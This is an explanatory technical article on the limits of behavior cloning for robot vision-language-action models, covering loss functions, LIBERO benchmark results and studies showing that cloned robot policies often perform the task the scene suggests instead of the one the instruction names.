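# The limits of behavior cloning from expert actions alone, compared with preference-based and contrastive training

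## How robots are trained to copy expert demonstrations

Behavior cloning (BC) is the most common way to teach a robot arm a task. A person performs the task, usually by steering the robot, while a computer records the camera images and the robot's actions at each moment. A neural network then learns to reproduce the recorded action when it receives similar input. The trained network, called a policy, maps what the robot senses and the instruction it receives to a motion.

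Behavior cloning learns only from correct actions, which is called positive-only supervision. No action in the recordings is labeled as wrong or as worse than another. Preference-based and contrastive training add such labels. It is still unclear how much a robot loses without them, because cloned robots score very well on standard tests but sometimes perform the task that the scene suggests instead of the one in the instruction.

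### What a demonstration contains

Collecting demonstrations is slow manual work. According to *How Google taught LLMs to control robots and started a robotics boom* (Lee, 2026), workers steered 13 robots for 17 months to record more than 130,000 demonstrations for RT-2, a robot model that Google announced in 2023. The tasks included opening drawers and putting objects into them.

Software then cuts each recording into time steps, and each step becomes one training example. *π0* (Black, Brown and colleagues, 2024) describes the usual format. The input is two or three camera images, a language command and the robot's joint angles. The output is an action chunk, a short sequence of motor commands that the policy predicts all at once. In *π0*, each chunk has 50 commands, or about one second of motion at the model's top rate of 50 commands per second. This format has no field for an action that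 the robot should have avoided.

Teams often discard failed demonstrations because cloning trains the robot to copy everything in the data, including the failures. Black, Brown and colleagues (2025), in *π0.5*, kept only successful episodes below a length limit for the last stage of training. In *Fine-Tuning Vision-Language-Action Models*, Kim, Finn and Liang (2025) report that their policy averaged 97.1% on a simulated benchmark when they removed failed demonstrations and near-motionless steps from the training data, and 94.5% when they used the uncleaned data.

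### Vision-language-action models

A vision-language-action model (VLA) is a policy that starts as a vision-language model, a network trained on images and text from the web, and then learns to turn camera images and an instruction into robot motions. RT-2 responded to a prompt with a text string of numbers, such as "1 128 91 241 5 101 127 217", which encoded a target position, a rotation and a gripper opening. The robot moved a few inches, took a new picture, and repeated the process.

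Three later models recur in the research on cloning and its alternatives, and they differ mainly in how they produce actions.

OpenVLA-OFT is a revised way of fine-tuning OpenVLA, an open model with 7 billion parameters. Much like RT-2, the original OpenVLA splits each of seven action dimensions (three for position, three for orientation, one for the gripper) into 256 bins. It then predicts a bin for each dimension in turn as a token, the unit a language model writes in. Kim and colleagues replaced this with direct regression, in which the network outputs the numbers themselves for a chunk of eight time steps at once.

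π0, from the company Physical Intelligence, joins a 3-billion-parameter vision-language model to a smaller "action expert" of 300 million parameters. The expert generates chunks by flow matching, a method that starts from random noise and moves it step by step toward a plausible action.

π0.5 uses both. It first trains on compressed action tokens, which is faster, and then adds a flow-matching expert for smooth real-time control.

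*An Anatomy of Vision-Language-Action Models* (Xu, Zhang and colleagues, 2025) describes the field as moving from tokens to continuous outputs of this kind.

### The cloning loss

A loss is the number that training tries to make small. In its first common form, the BC loss is the negative log-likelihood of the expert's action:

$$L_{\text{BC}}(\theta) = -\,\mathbb{E}_{(o,\,\ell,\,A)\sim D}\big[\log \pi_\theta(A \mid o, \ell)\big]$$

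Here $D$ is the set of demonstrations, $o$ an observation, $\ell$ the instruction and $A$ the expert's action chunk. The policy $\pi_\theta$ has adjustable weights $\theta$, and $\pi_\theta(A \mid o,\ell)$ is the probability it gives to that chunk, given $o$ and $\ell$. The symbol $\mathbb{E}$ means an average over the examples. The loss falls as the policy gives the expert's chunk a higher probability.

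Suppose a training example has the instruction "pick up the alphabet soup and place it in the basket", and one number in the expert's action is 0.30, which sets how far the gripper moves forward on a scale from −1 to 1. A token-based policy such as OpenVLA puts this value in the 167th of its 256 bins. If the policy currently gives that bin a probability of 2%, the loss is −ln 0.02, or about 3.9. The training program calculates how each weight affects the loss and shifts all the weights slightly to lower it. This step might raise the bin's probability to 3% and reduce the loss to 3.5. Training repeats this over batches of examples, often for hundreds of thousands of steps. When the same procedure is used to adapt an already trained model to new tasks, it is usually called supervised fine-tuning (SFT).

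Direct regression is also a form of maximum-likelihood training. Kim and colleagues minimize the average absolute difference between predicted and recorded actions. This is equivalent to maximizing the log-likelihood of the expert's actions, assuming they follow a sharply peaked (Laplace) distribution of fixed width centered on the prediction.

The second common form is the flow-matching loss. The program draws a chunk of pure random noise $\epsilon$ and a time $\tau$ between 0 and 1, and mixes noise and expert action in that proportion:

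$$A^\tau = \tau A + (1-\tau)\,\epsilon$$

At $\tau = 0$ the mixture is all noise, and at $\tau = 1$ it is the expert's action. The straight path from one to the other has the constant velocity $A - \epsilon$, and the network $v_\theta$ learns to predict this velocity from the mixture, the time, the observation and the instruction:

$$L_{\text{FM}}(\theta) = \mathbb{E}\,\big\| v_\theta(A^\tau, \tau, o, \ell) - (A - \epsilon) \big\|^2$$

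In the soup example, let the noise value be −0.50 and $\tau$ be 0.25. The mixture is 0.25 × 0.30 + 0.75 × (−0.50) = −0.30, and the target velocity is 0.30 − (−0.50) = 0.80. If the network predicts 0.60, the squared error is 0.04, and the weight update pushes the prediction toward 0.80. The real robot has no expert action to mix in, so the policy starts from newly sampled noise and repeatedly moves it along the predicted velocity until it becomes an action chunk. π0 does this in ten small steps.

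(Readers who consult the papers will meet a clash of signs. Black and colleagues print the target as $\epsilon - A$, which does not fit their own rule for generating actions. *Qwen-VLA* (2026), a model from the Qwen team, uses $\epsilon - A$ correctly, because it places the noise at $\tau = 1$ and runs the process backward.)

Flow matching is appealing because it can represent several good answers. If some demonstrators reach around a box from the left and others from the right, regression predicts one value in between, which may lead into the box. A flow-matching policy can map some noise samples to the left path and others to the right. In practice the difference may be small. On simulated tasks, Kim and colleagues measured 95.3% success with regression and 95.4% with diffusion, a close relative of flow matching. Flow matching also makes the probability of an action harder to compute. A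 token-based policy gives this probability directly, but a flow-matching policy defines it only implicitly, so methods that need it require a workaround. *Qwen-VLA* injects noise into the generating steps to make the probabilities computable.

### Why cloning is the standard recipe

BC doesn't need a reward, which is a numerical score for how well the robot is doing. Rewards are scarce in manipulation, where the only natural one is often a single success signal at the end of a long sequence of motions. The *LIBERO* benchmark (Liu, Zhu and colleagues, 2023) uses BC for this reason, and because it keeps the resources needed for training manageable. BC is also stable because the dataset and the target for each example are fixed, while in reinforcement learning the robot's changing behavior generates the data.

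Behavior cloning also scales. Token-based cloning is next-token prediction, so robot researchers can reuse the software and methods of language models largely unchanged. π0 was trained on about 10,000 hours of robot data. For π0.5, Black and colleagues varied the number of homes and other locations in part of the training data from 3 to 104, while keeping the number of samples each model saw the same. With more locations, the robot generally performed better in unfamiliar rooms and more often picked up the object named in the command. More varied correct examples can therefore improve instruction following on their own, which makes it harder to credit such a gain to negative examples.

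The BC loss measures how closely the policy resembles the expert, which is only a stand-in for the user's real goal of getting the soup into the basket. *Qwen-VLA* gives this mismatch as the reason for its last training stage, noting that a policy can match the demonstrations closely and still fail once its own small errors carry it into situations that no demonstration covers.

In 2026, behavior cloning is often the first part of a longer training pipeline. The *Qwen-VLA* recipe has three stages of imitation, the last of which is supervised fine-tuning (SFT), followed by reinforcement learning in simulation with a reward of 1 for a completed task and 0 otherwise. *Meituan-Robotics-0* (2026), a model for tabletop work, begins its final phase with SFT on successful demonstrations. It then adds human corrections, the robot's own attempts with their outcomes, and pairs that match a segment of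 robot behavior with the human behavior that replaced it.

Some of the training that follows supervised fine-tuning (SFT) is also behavior cloning. In *The End of Robot Learning and The Last Research Agenda*, the roboticist Vedder describes robot labs as scaling up imitation and then refining it with variants of DAgger, a procedure in which people supply the correct action in situations the policy itself has reached. These corrections add positive examples from more useful situations. Vedder expects this approach to fall short and argues that reinforcement learning must come next, as it did for language models.

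Physical Intelligence trained *π0.7* (2026) on both demonstrations and mediocre robot attempts, with notes on their quality and speed in the prompt. It matched the success rates of specialist models that the company had tuned with reinforcement learning. But some of the training data came from those specialists, so the result is not evidence that demonstrations alone would have been enough.

### The LIBERO benchmark

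Much of the evidence on cloned policies comes from LIBERO, a set of simulated tasks for a robot arm. Liu and colleagues built it in 2023 to study lifelong learning, where a robot learns tasks one after another without forgetting the earlier ones. It has 130 tasks, each with a written instruction and 50 demonstrations by people steering the simulated arm. VLA researchers mostly use 40 of the tasks, in four suites of ten:

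- LIBERO-Spatial: put a bowl on a plate, where two identical bowls differ only in where they stand.
- LIBERO-Object: pick up and place a different object in each task.
- LIBERO-Goal: the same objects in the same arrangement every time, with only the goal changing.
- LIBERO-Long: ten longer tasks with several steps.

The policy's performance is measured by its success rate. The simulator counts an attempt as a success if a formal condition, such as the soup being in the basket, becomes true within the time limit. In the standard protocol, as *NF-VLA* (2026) describes it, the policy makes 50 attempts at each task, 2,000 in all. These are the same tasks it trained on.

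*Beyond Which* (2026) lists these success rates, in percent:

| Model | Action output | Spatial | Object | Goal | Long | Average |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| OpenVLA | tokens | 84.7 | 88.4 | 79.2 | 53.7 | 76.5 |
| π0 | flow matching | 96.8 | 98.8 | 95.8 | 85.2 | 94.2 |
| OpenVLA-OFT | regression | 97.6 | 98.4 | 97.9 | 94.5 | 97.1 |
| π0.5 | flow matching | 98.8 | 98.2 | 98.0 | 92.4 | 96.9 |

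Kim and colleagues measured how much each change from OpenVLA to OpenVLA-OFT helped, starting from the same pretrained model. Predicting whole chunks of actions in parallel raised the average success rate from 76.5% to 90.2%. Replacing bins with regression raised it to 95.3%, and adding a wrist camera and joint readings raised it to 97.1%. Together, these changes added more than 20 points without any negative examples. If a method adds negative signals and beats plain OpenVLA by ten points, that gain alone therefore doesn't show that the negative signals helped.

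Newer models have little room to improve. *NF-VLA*, which trains purely on the likelihood of the demonstrated actions, succeeded in 1,967 of 2,000 attempts. *E0.5* (2026), which also learns to predict the future geometry of the scene, failed 22 times. Small differences between such high scores mean little, because chance alone typically moves a 2,000-attempt average by about 0.4 percentage points when the true success rate is 97%. Published figures for a single model differ by more than that, and *Qwen-VLA* lists π0.5 at 97.6%. Kim and colleagues also report the best of several saved versions of each policy, which slightly raises their reported success rates.

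High scores on familiar tasks don't show whether the policy uses the instruction at all. LIBERO-Goal is the only suite that pairs one scene with ten different instructions; in the others, the image alone can reveal the task. Researchers have therefore built harder tests from LIBERO. LIBERO-Plus changes camera angles, lighting, wording and layouts across 10,030 cases. LIBERO-Pro includes new tasks in scenes from the training set. *Training Reasoning Models in Simulation to Natively Use Real Robots* (2026) uses both. *When Vision Overrides Language* (2026) looked for cases in which the image overrides the instruction in the publicly released LIBERO versions of OpenVLA-OFT, π0 and π0.5, the same models whose high scores are given above.

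Besides demonstrations, a robot could learn from preference pairs, mismatched examples and scored attempts. A preference pair is two actions or attempts for the same situation, with one marked as better. Direct preference optimization (DPO) is one way to train on such pairs. A mismatched example combines a scene and an action with an instruction they do not fit, so that the policy, or a separate classifier called a discriminator, can learn to tell which combinations match. A scored attempt is a rollout (one try at the task by the policy itself) with a grade such as success or failure.

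## Why the cloning loss cannot mark an action as wrong

Preference pairs, mismatched examples and scored attempts all add a label that demonstrations lack. In *CounterAlign*, Kondoh, Ota and colleagues (2026) argue that robots fail when someone rewords a command or moves an object partly because this label is missing. They are right, with one qualification, that the cloning loss never marks an action as wrong. Their explanation of the failures is weaker, because several well-known problems of cloned robots have other causes.

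### Two policies with the same loss

Suppose a robot has to pick up a mug that stands beside a full glass, and it can only grasp the mug, wait, or knock over the glass. The expert grasped the mug. Two policies each give that action a probability of 98% and differ only in how they split the remaining 2% between waiting and knocking over the glass.

| | Grasp the mug (expert) | Wait | Knock over the glass | Loss |
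|---|---|---|---|---|
| Policy A | 0.98 | 0.02 | almost 0 | 0.020 |
| Policy B | 0.98 | almost 0 | 0.02 | 0.020 |

Policy A and Policy B both give the expert's action a probability of 0.98, so both have a loss of −ln 0.98 on this example, even though over 1,000 attempts Policy A would hesitate about 20 times and Policy B would spill about 20 glasses. The loss does not depend on how the remaining probability is divided among other actions. *A Unifying Lens on Supervised Fine-Tuning Through Target Distribution Design* (2026), a paper on language models, expresses this as a target distribution with a 1 for the token in the data and a 0 for every other token. A preference pair that ranked waiting above spilling would distinguish the two policies.

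The loss also gives a token-based policy no credit for near misses. In the soup example, the expert's forward motion of 0.30 fell into bin 167 of 256. Bin 168 would move the gripper almost the same distance, while bin 1 would move it backward as far as the scale allows. The loss doesn't distinguish between these two errors because it depends only on the probability the policy assigns to bin 167.

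### How raising one action lowers the rest

The qualification is that probabilities sum to one, so cloning does put some pressure on the other actions. A token-based policy computes a score $z_k$ for each possible action $k$, and a function called softmax converts the scores into probabilities $p_k$. The slope of the loss with respect to each score is:

$$\frac{\partial L_{\text{BC}}}{\partial z_k} = \begin{cases} p_k - 1 & \text{for the expert's action} \\ p_k & \text{for every other action} \end{cases}$$

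Gradient descent raises the score of the expert's action in proportion to 1 − p, where p is that action's current probability. It lowers the score of every other action in proportion to that action's own current probability.

That pressure has nothing to do with harm. Suppose the expert took the mug by the handle, and taking it by the rim would have worked just as well. One training step of size 1 then has this effect:

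| | By the handle (expert) | By the rim | Knock over the glass |
|---|---|---|---|
| Probability before | 60.0% | 30.0% | 10.0% |
| Change in score | +0.40 | −0.30 | −0.10 |
| Probability after | 74.1% | 18.4% | 7.5% |

The step pushes the good alternative down three times as hard as the accident, because the policy gave it three times the probability. The accident becomes rarer overall, but its share of the actions that differ from the expert's rises from 25% to 29%. Li, Chen and colleagues (2024), in *Preserving Diversity in Supervised Fine-Tuning of Large Language Models*, describe the same problem in text, where training on "I like coffee" also lowers the probability of "tea". They add that this pressure does not stop until the probability of every alternative is close to zero.

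In *Diversity or Precision?*, Wu, Wang and colleagues (2025) express this loss as a reinforcement learning reward of 1/p for the demonstrated token, where p is the probability the model assigns to it, and 0 for all other tokens. Reinforcement learning could instead give a spilled glass a negative reward. They also trained language models with a small penalty on tokens outside the 100 most likely. In the middle stage of training, these models generally did as well as models trained with the ordinary loss, or slightly better. However, the penalty depended on a token's rank and not on whether it caused damage, so the result is weak evidence about penalties for damaging actions.

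A weight of zero or more on a training example can strengthen, weaken or cancel the push toward the demonstrated token, but it cannot reverse it, as *Rethinking Token Reweighting for SFT* (2026) points out. This limit also applies to some methods that use negative examples. In their final step, Kondoh and colleagues multiply the flow-matching loss on expert actions by a weight that is always positive. Mismatched examples help set that weight, but the policy still trains only toward actions the expert took.

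The table above also assumes that training can adjust each score separately. In a real network, the same weights produce the scores in every situation, so raising the score of one action can also raise the scores of similar actions. Hong, Lee and Thorne (2024), in *ORPO*, fine-tuned a small language model on only the preferred answers from pairs that people had ranked. The probability of the rejected answers also rose. Because probabilities must sum to one, text that resembled neither answer became less likely. Similarly, a robot trained on grasping mugs could become more likely to grasp other nearby objects.

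### Distance from the demonstration is not damage

The regression and flow matching losses do grow with the distance between the prediction and the target, but they don't depend on the consequences of the error. If the glass stands two centimeters to the left of the expert's path, a prediction two centimeters too far left gets the same regression loss as one two centimeters too far right, even though only the first would hit the glass. Flow matching is symmetric in the same way, but it measures the error in the predicted velocity instead of the action.

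The importance of an error also depends on when it happens. Ciftci, Kang and colleagues (2026), in *Where Small Mistakes Matter*, give the example of a robot arm stacking cubes. The arm can recover from a small error made during the approach, but the same error just before the grasp can ruin the attempt. The standard loss weights both moments equally. *Critical Interval MSE* (2026) adds that long, easy movements can dominate the average error and hide the mistakes that decide success.

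To find the critical moments, Ciftci and colleagues froze a trained policy and trained a second network to disturb its actions slightly so that the task would fail. They call a situation critical if the worst small disturbance there makes failure much more likely. In a hammering task, situations were most critical just before the grasp, as the gripper lined up with the handle. Cloning improved when they gave critical moments more weight. Every action in the training set was still correct, so the information about consequences had to come from outside the demonstrations, through weights based on attempts that had succeeded or failed.

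In *Does Validation Loss Predict Real-Robot Success?*, Cowling (2026) tested whether policies that match the expert more closely succeed more often on a real robot. He trained four kinds of policy to pick up a green ball and drop it in a basket, compared their predictions with 25 demonstrations not used in training, and ran 930 attempts on the arm. The policy with the lowest error succeeded in 3 of 110 attempts. Part of this mismatch comes from the measurement, since he scored some policies over longer stretches of motion than others. But two policies scored over the same length of motion had almost equal errors, 4.98 and 5.11, and succeeded 38% and 73% of the time.

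In most of these failures, the arm never left its starting position. The demonstrations contain no examples of this failure, because the person always moved eventually, but the policy had copied the waiting at the start. Cowling largely removed the failure by cutting those idle seconds from each training demonstration, without adding negative examples to mark standing still as wrong. In matched comparisons, success rose from 2 of 40 attempts to 34 of 70.

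### What unlimited demonstrations would achieve

With unlimited data, cloning would not need negative labels to copy the expert. Wang and Yang (2026), in *A Recipe for Physical Action Model Training*, split the average log-likelihood loss into two parts:

$$-\mathbb{E}\big[\log \pi(A \mid o,\ell)\big] = H(A \mid o,\ell) + \mathbb{E}\big[D_{\text{KL}}\big(p(\cdot \mid o,\ell)\,\|\,\pi(\cdot \mid o,\ell)\big)\big]$$

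Here $p$ is the expert's distribution of actions. The entropy $H$ measures how unpredictable the expert is, and no policy can reduce it. The KL divergence $D_{\text{KL}}$ measures the mismatch between expert and policy, and is zero only when the two distributions are equal. The best possible policy therefore reproduces the expert's distribution and gives zero probability to any action the expert never takes.

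More data would also settle the case of the glass. If the expert always grasps the mug, both policies can still improve by reducing their stray 2% to zero. If the expert waits 2% of the time, some demonstrations show waiting, and Policy B has a very large loss on those. Foster, Block and Misra (2024), in *Is Behavior Cloning All You Need?*, prove how quickly the learned policy converges to the expert's when the network can represent the expert's policy. Their bound on the squared distance between the two policies' distributions of whole trajectories shrinks in proportion to 1/n, where n is the number of demonstrations.

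Real datasets are finite, and a rare bad action can keep some probability because training has not yet pushed it to zero. The problem is larger for combinations of scene and instruction that are missing from the data, because the loss averages only over recorded examples. Suppose every demonstration in a certain kitchen has the command "pick up the mug". A policy that would reach for the bowl when asked for it can have the same training loss as one that would reach for the mug regardless of the command. The robot's response to a request for the bowl then depends on how the network generalizes, for instance from its pretraining on web text or from other kitchens in the data.

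A mismatched example can fill part of this gap by labeling the motion toward the mug as wrong for the command "pick up the bowl". Creating one by swapping the command requires no new robot time, but the new command may occasionally fit the motion. Kondoh and colleagues reduce this risk by treating some swapped examples as unlabeled. The mismatched example excludes one motion but doesn't show the robot how to reach the bowl, while a single demonstration of picking up the bowl would do both. The underlying problem is therefore a gap in coverage, which either kind of example can reduce.

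### What it costs to ignore the instruction

The loss can also put an exact price on ignoring language. Take the best policy that uses both the image and the instruction. Its loss equals the expert's remaining unpredictability, $H(a \mid o,\ell)$. Now take a policy that receives only the image. The best it can do is to reproduce the mix of actions that experts took in that scene across all instructions, and its loss is $H(a \mid o)$. The difference is the penalty for ignoring the instruction:

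$$H(a \mid o) - H(a \mid o,\ell) = I(a;\ell \mid o)$$

The right-hand side is the conditional mutual information, which measures how much information the instruction adds about the action once the scene is known. This result follows from a more general one by Wang and Yang. When a policy's input is reduced, its loss includes one term for the information about the action that was removed and another for how far the policy is from the best one possible with the remaining input. A larger network can reduce only the second term.

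In an example scene with a mug and a bowl, the instruction always determines which object the expert picks up. The table gives the penalty in nats, the unit of information based on natural logarithms.

| Demonstrations in this scene | Best image-only policy | Penalty for ignoring the instruction |
|---|---|---|
| 100 mug | mug 100% | 0 |
| 100 mug, 5 bowl | mug 95.2%, bowl 4.8% | 0.19 nats |
| 50 mug, 50 bowl | mug 50%, bowl 50% | 0.69 nats |

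In the middle row, the image-only policy has a loss of 0.05 on each mug demonstration and 3.04 on each bowl demonstration, for an average of 0.19, so five bowl demonstrations out of 105 are enough to make the instruction useful.

Regression behaves similarly. Suppose the mug and the bowl are 20 centimeters apart, and an image-only policy minimizes the average absolute error. With only mug demonstrations, its error is zero. If five bowl demonstrations are added, the policy still heads for the mug, and its average error is about one centimeter. With an even split, the average error is ten centimeters.

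With a penalty of zero, a policy that uses the instruction and one that ignores it can have the same loss, so which one training finds depends on something other than the loss. The policy may still learn to use the instruction, but it may instead learn a vision shortcut, the failure that *When Vision Overrides Language* aims to measure.

More variety raises the penalty for ignoring the instruction only when different instructions lead to different actions in the same scene. A hundred ways of saying "pick up the mug" leave the penalty at zero because they all lead to the same action. Adding a second kitchen where the expert always picks up the bowl also leaves it at zero, because the image still reveals the task. LIBERO-Goal meets the condition with ten equally common tasks in one scene, so the penalty can reach ln 10, or about 2.3 nats, at the start of an attempt. Glossop, Chen and colleagues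 (2025) use the same quantity in *CAST* to justify adding new instructions with matching actions to existing scenes. All of these examples are positive, so pressure to follow instructions doesn't require negative ones.

### One instruction for a whole trajectory

Robot datasets tend to make this penalty small. *APT* (Xu, Zhu and colleagues, 2026) notes that a trajectory of T time steps contains T images and T actions but only one instruction, so the data contain far more images and actions than language. The paper also assumes that most images nearly determine their instruction. For example, if a drawer is visible, the command is very probably to open or close it.

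Let ε be the small amount of uncertainty about the instruction that remains after seeing the image, $H(\ell \mid o)$. The instruction cannot tell the policy more about the action than the policy could not already infer about the instruction itself, so the penalty is at most ε:

$$0 \le I(a;\ell \mid o) \le H(\ell \mid o) \le \varepsilon$$

An image-only policy can therefore come within ε of the best possible loss. Xu and colleagues argue that training from random weights tends to find this solution because it is simpler. That claim is a hypothesis about how networks learn, and the inequality doesn't prove it.

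How much the instruction matters depends on how long the images stay ambiguous, not on the number of time steps alone. Every trajectory in LIBERO-Goal also has many images and one instruction, yet the first image fits all ten tasks. Once the gripper hovers over the bowl, the image shows where the expert is going, and the instruction adds almost nothing. Suppose mug and bowl demonstrations are equally common, and the first 20 of 100 time steps look the same for both. Ignoring the instruction then adds 0.69 nats to the loss at each of those 20 steps and about zero afterward, for an average of only 0.14 nats per step over the trajectory. Most of the training examples therefore do little to train the policy to use the instruction, even in a balanced dataset.

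*APT* suggests that starting weights and the order of training matter, as well as the size of the penalty. Xu and colleagues first trained the action-generating part of the network on images alone, then added language. In a simulated pick-and-place test, this method succeeded with unfamiliar objects 84% of the time, compared with 56% for training everything together. It did so without negative examples, even though the first stage deliberately teaches the image-only policy that the theory treats as a problem.

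### Errors that grow during a task

The small errors that move a cloned policy away from its demonstrations can also build up, because each action changes what the cameras show next and the policy's next motion is likely to be worse when the view is unfamiliar.

*Efficient Reductions for Imitation Learning* (Ross and Bagnell, 2010) showed that the resulting bound on how much worse the cloned policy can do than the expert grows with the square of the task's length. Suppose a policy errs with probability 0.001 at each step and never recovers from its first error. In a task of 100 steps, it spends about 5 steps off course on average. If each error affected only its own step, the average would be 0.1. Without recovery, doubling the task to 200 steps nearly quadruples the average, from about 5 to about 19.

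This result encouraged methods such as DAgger, which add expert corrections. Foster and colleagues later showed that the picture is often less bleak when training uses the log-likelihood loss. For an expert who always acts the same way in the same situation, the gap between the expert's and the policy's expected reward is, with probability at least 1 − δ, no more than

$$8R\,\frac{\log(2|\Pi|/\delta)}{n}$$

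where $n$ is the number of demonstrations, $R$ is the largest total reward that a task can give, and $|\Pi|$ is the number of policies that the training could choose from. If the only reward is a single point for success, $R$ is 1 and the length of the task does not appear at all. If each step earns its own reward, the gap grows in proportion to the length, not to its square.

The proof compares whole trajectories, using the probability that the policy and the expert disagree at least once during a task. This probability is the same whichever of them is in control, so the errors that matter on the robot are no more frequent than those in the demonstrations.

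With rewards at every step, quadratic growth still occurs if the policy has separate parameters for each time step or if the expert's choices are partly random. The first condition doesn't apply to VLAs, because they share weights across time steps. Foster and colleagues also assume that the network can represent the expert exactly, which may not be true of real networks.

*The Pitfalls of Imitation Learning when Actions are Continuous* (Simchowitz, Pfrommer and Jadbabaie, 2025) notes that the distances in the earlier proofs are too strict for continuous motor commands. If the expert always outputs 0.300 and the policy always outputs 0.301, they count as completely different because their actions never match exactly. A guarantee therefore has to allow for small errors, but these can grow. An error of 0.1 millimeters that increases by 5% per step reaches 13 millimeters after 100 steps.

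Simchowitz and colleagues prove that errors can grow exponentially in this way even when the expert is smooth and predictable and disturbances to the system die out on their own. They construct two possible systems, each with its own expert. Each expert keeps its own system steady but would destabilize the other system. The demonstrations contain too little information to tell which system the robot is in, so a smooth, deterministic policy that imitates the expert closely must destabilize one of the two systems. In their simulation of such a system, sending no commands eventually led to smaller errors than any of the trained policies.

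This is a worst case that need not occur for every robot. In experiments by Foster and colleagues with a simulated walking robot, which also has continuous commands, the gap to the expert did not grow with the length of the task. A policy can also avoid the problem by producing action chunks or by generating actions from noise, as diffusion policies do, and ordinary cloning avoids it if the expert's demonstrations cover enough different situations. *Action Chunking and Exploratory Data Collection Yield Exponential Improvements in Behavior Cloning* (2025) studies two of these remedies. Simchowitz and colleagues prove that expert trajectories alone can be insufficient for any policy and any training method, but only for systems that are unstable by nature.

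Missing negative labels don't cause this drift. The theorem covers every algorithm that learns only from expert trajectories, including offline reinforcement learning. Pairing the same trajectories with wrong instructions adds labels but no new motions, so it doesn't avoid the limit. Failed robot attempts, however, contain situations that the expert never reached. If a policy drifts less after training on them, the cause could be the new situations, the failure labels, or both. To isolate the effect of the labels, an experiment would have to give a positive-only method the same situations, with the correct action for each.

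## How often cloned robots ignore their instructions

If every demonstration in a scene shows the same task, a policy can ignore the instruction without raising its training loss. In recent tests, policies placed in scenes where they had trained on only one task usually repeated that task, even when the instruction named another. In a scene where they had trained on ten tasks, the same policies nearly always performed the requested one.

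### New instructions in familiar scenes

*When Vision Overrides Language*, from February 2026, introduced the LIBERO-CF benchmark (CF stands for "counterfactual"). It keeps the scenes of LIBERO but gives the robot a different instruction, one that it could carry out in that scene. The 50 tasks form four suites:

- CF-Spatial (15 tasks): handle an object that was only part of the background in training.
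- CF-Object (10 tasks): handle a different object from the one in the training task.
- CF-Long (10 tasks): complete several steps with new target objects.
- CF-OOD (15 tasks): handle objects that never appeared in the fine-tuning data.

Each policy made 50 attempts at each task. The researchers measured the success rate and the grounding rate, which is the share of attempts in which the gripper touched the object named in the instruction. They also checked each attempt against the scene's old training task, calling behavior "faithful" if it matched the new instruction and "biased" if it matched the old task. One attempt can count as both if the gripper touches both objects. The table gives averages over the four suites, in percent.

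| Policy | Touched the new object | Touched the old object | Completed the new task | Completed the old task |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| OpenVLA-OFT | 4.7 | 83.6 | 0.4 | 78.6 |
| π0 | 28.8 | 63.0 | 9.6 | 45.0 |
| π0.5 | 30.8 | 65.6 | 13.2 | 60.9 |
| X-VLA | 37.3 | 56.1 | 13.8 | 39.3 |

π0.5 completed the old task more than four times as often as the one in the instruction. Its low success rate on new tasks partly reflects missing skill, because it completed fewer than half as many new tasks as it touched correct objects. A new task can require a grasp or a placement that no demonstration showed. The rates for the old task don't have this problem, since a robot that completes the old task after receiving a new instruction has clearly not followed it.

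The size of the effect varies widely. On CF-Object, OpenVLA-OFT never completed the new task and completed the old one in 97.6% of attempts. On CF-Long, X-VLA, a smaller model with 0.9 billion parameters, completed the new task in 47.6% of attempts and the old one in 9.1%. LIBERO-CF has no counterpart to LIBERO-Goal, the suite with ten trained tasks in one scene, so its averages describe conditions that favor the vision shortcut, not how often robots ignore instructions in general.

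The same failure occurred on a real robot arm. The researchers fine-tuned π0.5 on 20 demonstrations of one task in each scene and one demonstration of each of two other tasks. In one scene, three identical cups stood in a row, and most demonstrations showed the robot taking the middle one. The robot still took the middle cup in 8 of 10 attempts when told to take the left cup, and in 7 of 10 when told to take the right. It did much better with soft drinks, reaching for the correct can in 19 of 20 attempts when told to pick up Sprite or Fanta after training mostly on Coke. In another scene, the robot had learned to put an apple and then a banana on a tray. When told to move only the apple, it often moved the banana as well.

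### Removing the instruction or the usual object

The researchers also ran the original LIBERO tasks with an empty instruction. The table gives success rates in percent.

| Policy | Spatial | Object | Goal | Long | Average | Average with instructions |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| OpenVLA-OFT | 83.2 | 98.2 | 10.0 | 85.0 | 69.1 | 97.1 |
| π0 | 28.0 | 26.8 | 3.4 | 15.6 | 18.5 | 94.2 |
| π0.5 | 68.2 | 56.6 | 10.2 | 71.6 | 51.7 | 96.9 |

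LIBERO-Goal is the exception. OpenVLA-OFT and π0.5 succeeded there close to 10% of the time, which is the rate a policy would achieve by always performing the same one of the ten tasks.

An empty instruction is also unfamiliar input, so success may drop because it disrupts the policy. This probably explains part of π0's low score on LIBERO-Long, where it completed 15.6% of the tasks with no instruction. When the instruction on CF-Long named a different task, π0 still completed the old one in 63.1% of attempts. *LangForce* (2026) avoided the problem by training a policy without any language. That policy succeeded in 90.2% of attempts on Spatial, 99.6% on Object and 86.0% on Long, but only 9.8% on Goal. The images alone are therefore enough for most tasks in three of the four suites.

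Instructions can still affect a policy that receives them. *When Vision Overrides Language* mapped where π0.5 closed its gripper in 50 attempts. With the familiar instruction, the grasps clustered tightly around the usual object. With a new instruction, they spread over both the usual object and the named one, so the new words influenced the robot but often not enough to change its target.

To test whether the usual object was drawing the robot away, the researchers removed it from the CF-Spatial scenes and kept the new instructions. Across OpenVLA-OFT, π0 and π0.5, average success rose from 20.0% to 40.0% and the grounding rate from 39.0% to 64.4%. π0.5 improved most, from 24.4% to 54.4% success, so the usual object had been preventing it from completing many tasks it could perform. However, removing an object also leaves fewer wrong ones to grasp, so even a policy that ignored the instructions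 would touch the correct object more often. OpenVLA-OFT still touched the correct object in only 31.9% of attempts.

### LIBERO-PRO: which changes a memorized motion survives

Two earlier benchmarks changed many other features of the LIBERO tasks. *LIBERO-PRO* (Zhou, Xu and colleagues, 2025) changed one feature at a time and gave each policy 50 attempts per task. The table shows success rates in percent, averaged over the four suites. Its second column shows whether a robot could succeed by repeating the motion from training.

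| Change | Could the old motion succeed? | OpenVLA | π0 | π0.5 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | yes | 97 | 92 | 97 |
| Object's color, texture or size | usually | 93 | 91 | 96 |
| Instruction reworded, same task | yes | 97 | 91 | 96 |
| Different surroundings | usually | 68 | 39 | 53 |
| Objects in new positions | rarely | 0 | 0 | 21 |
| Different task | no | 0 | 0 | 1 |

Zhou and colleagues conclude that the high scores on LIBERO come from memorized motions. Individual trials support this. In a task to put salad dressing in a basket, the robot made the same motion when the instruction was "xxx", and also when alphabet soup replaced the dressing. Policies that could separately put a bowl on the stove and turn the stove on failed when one instruction combined the two tasks.

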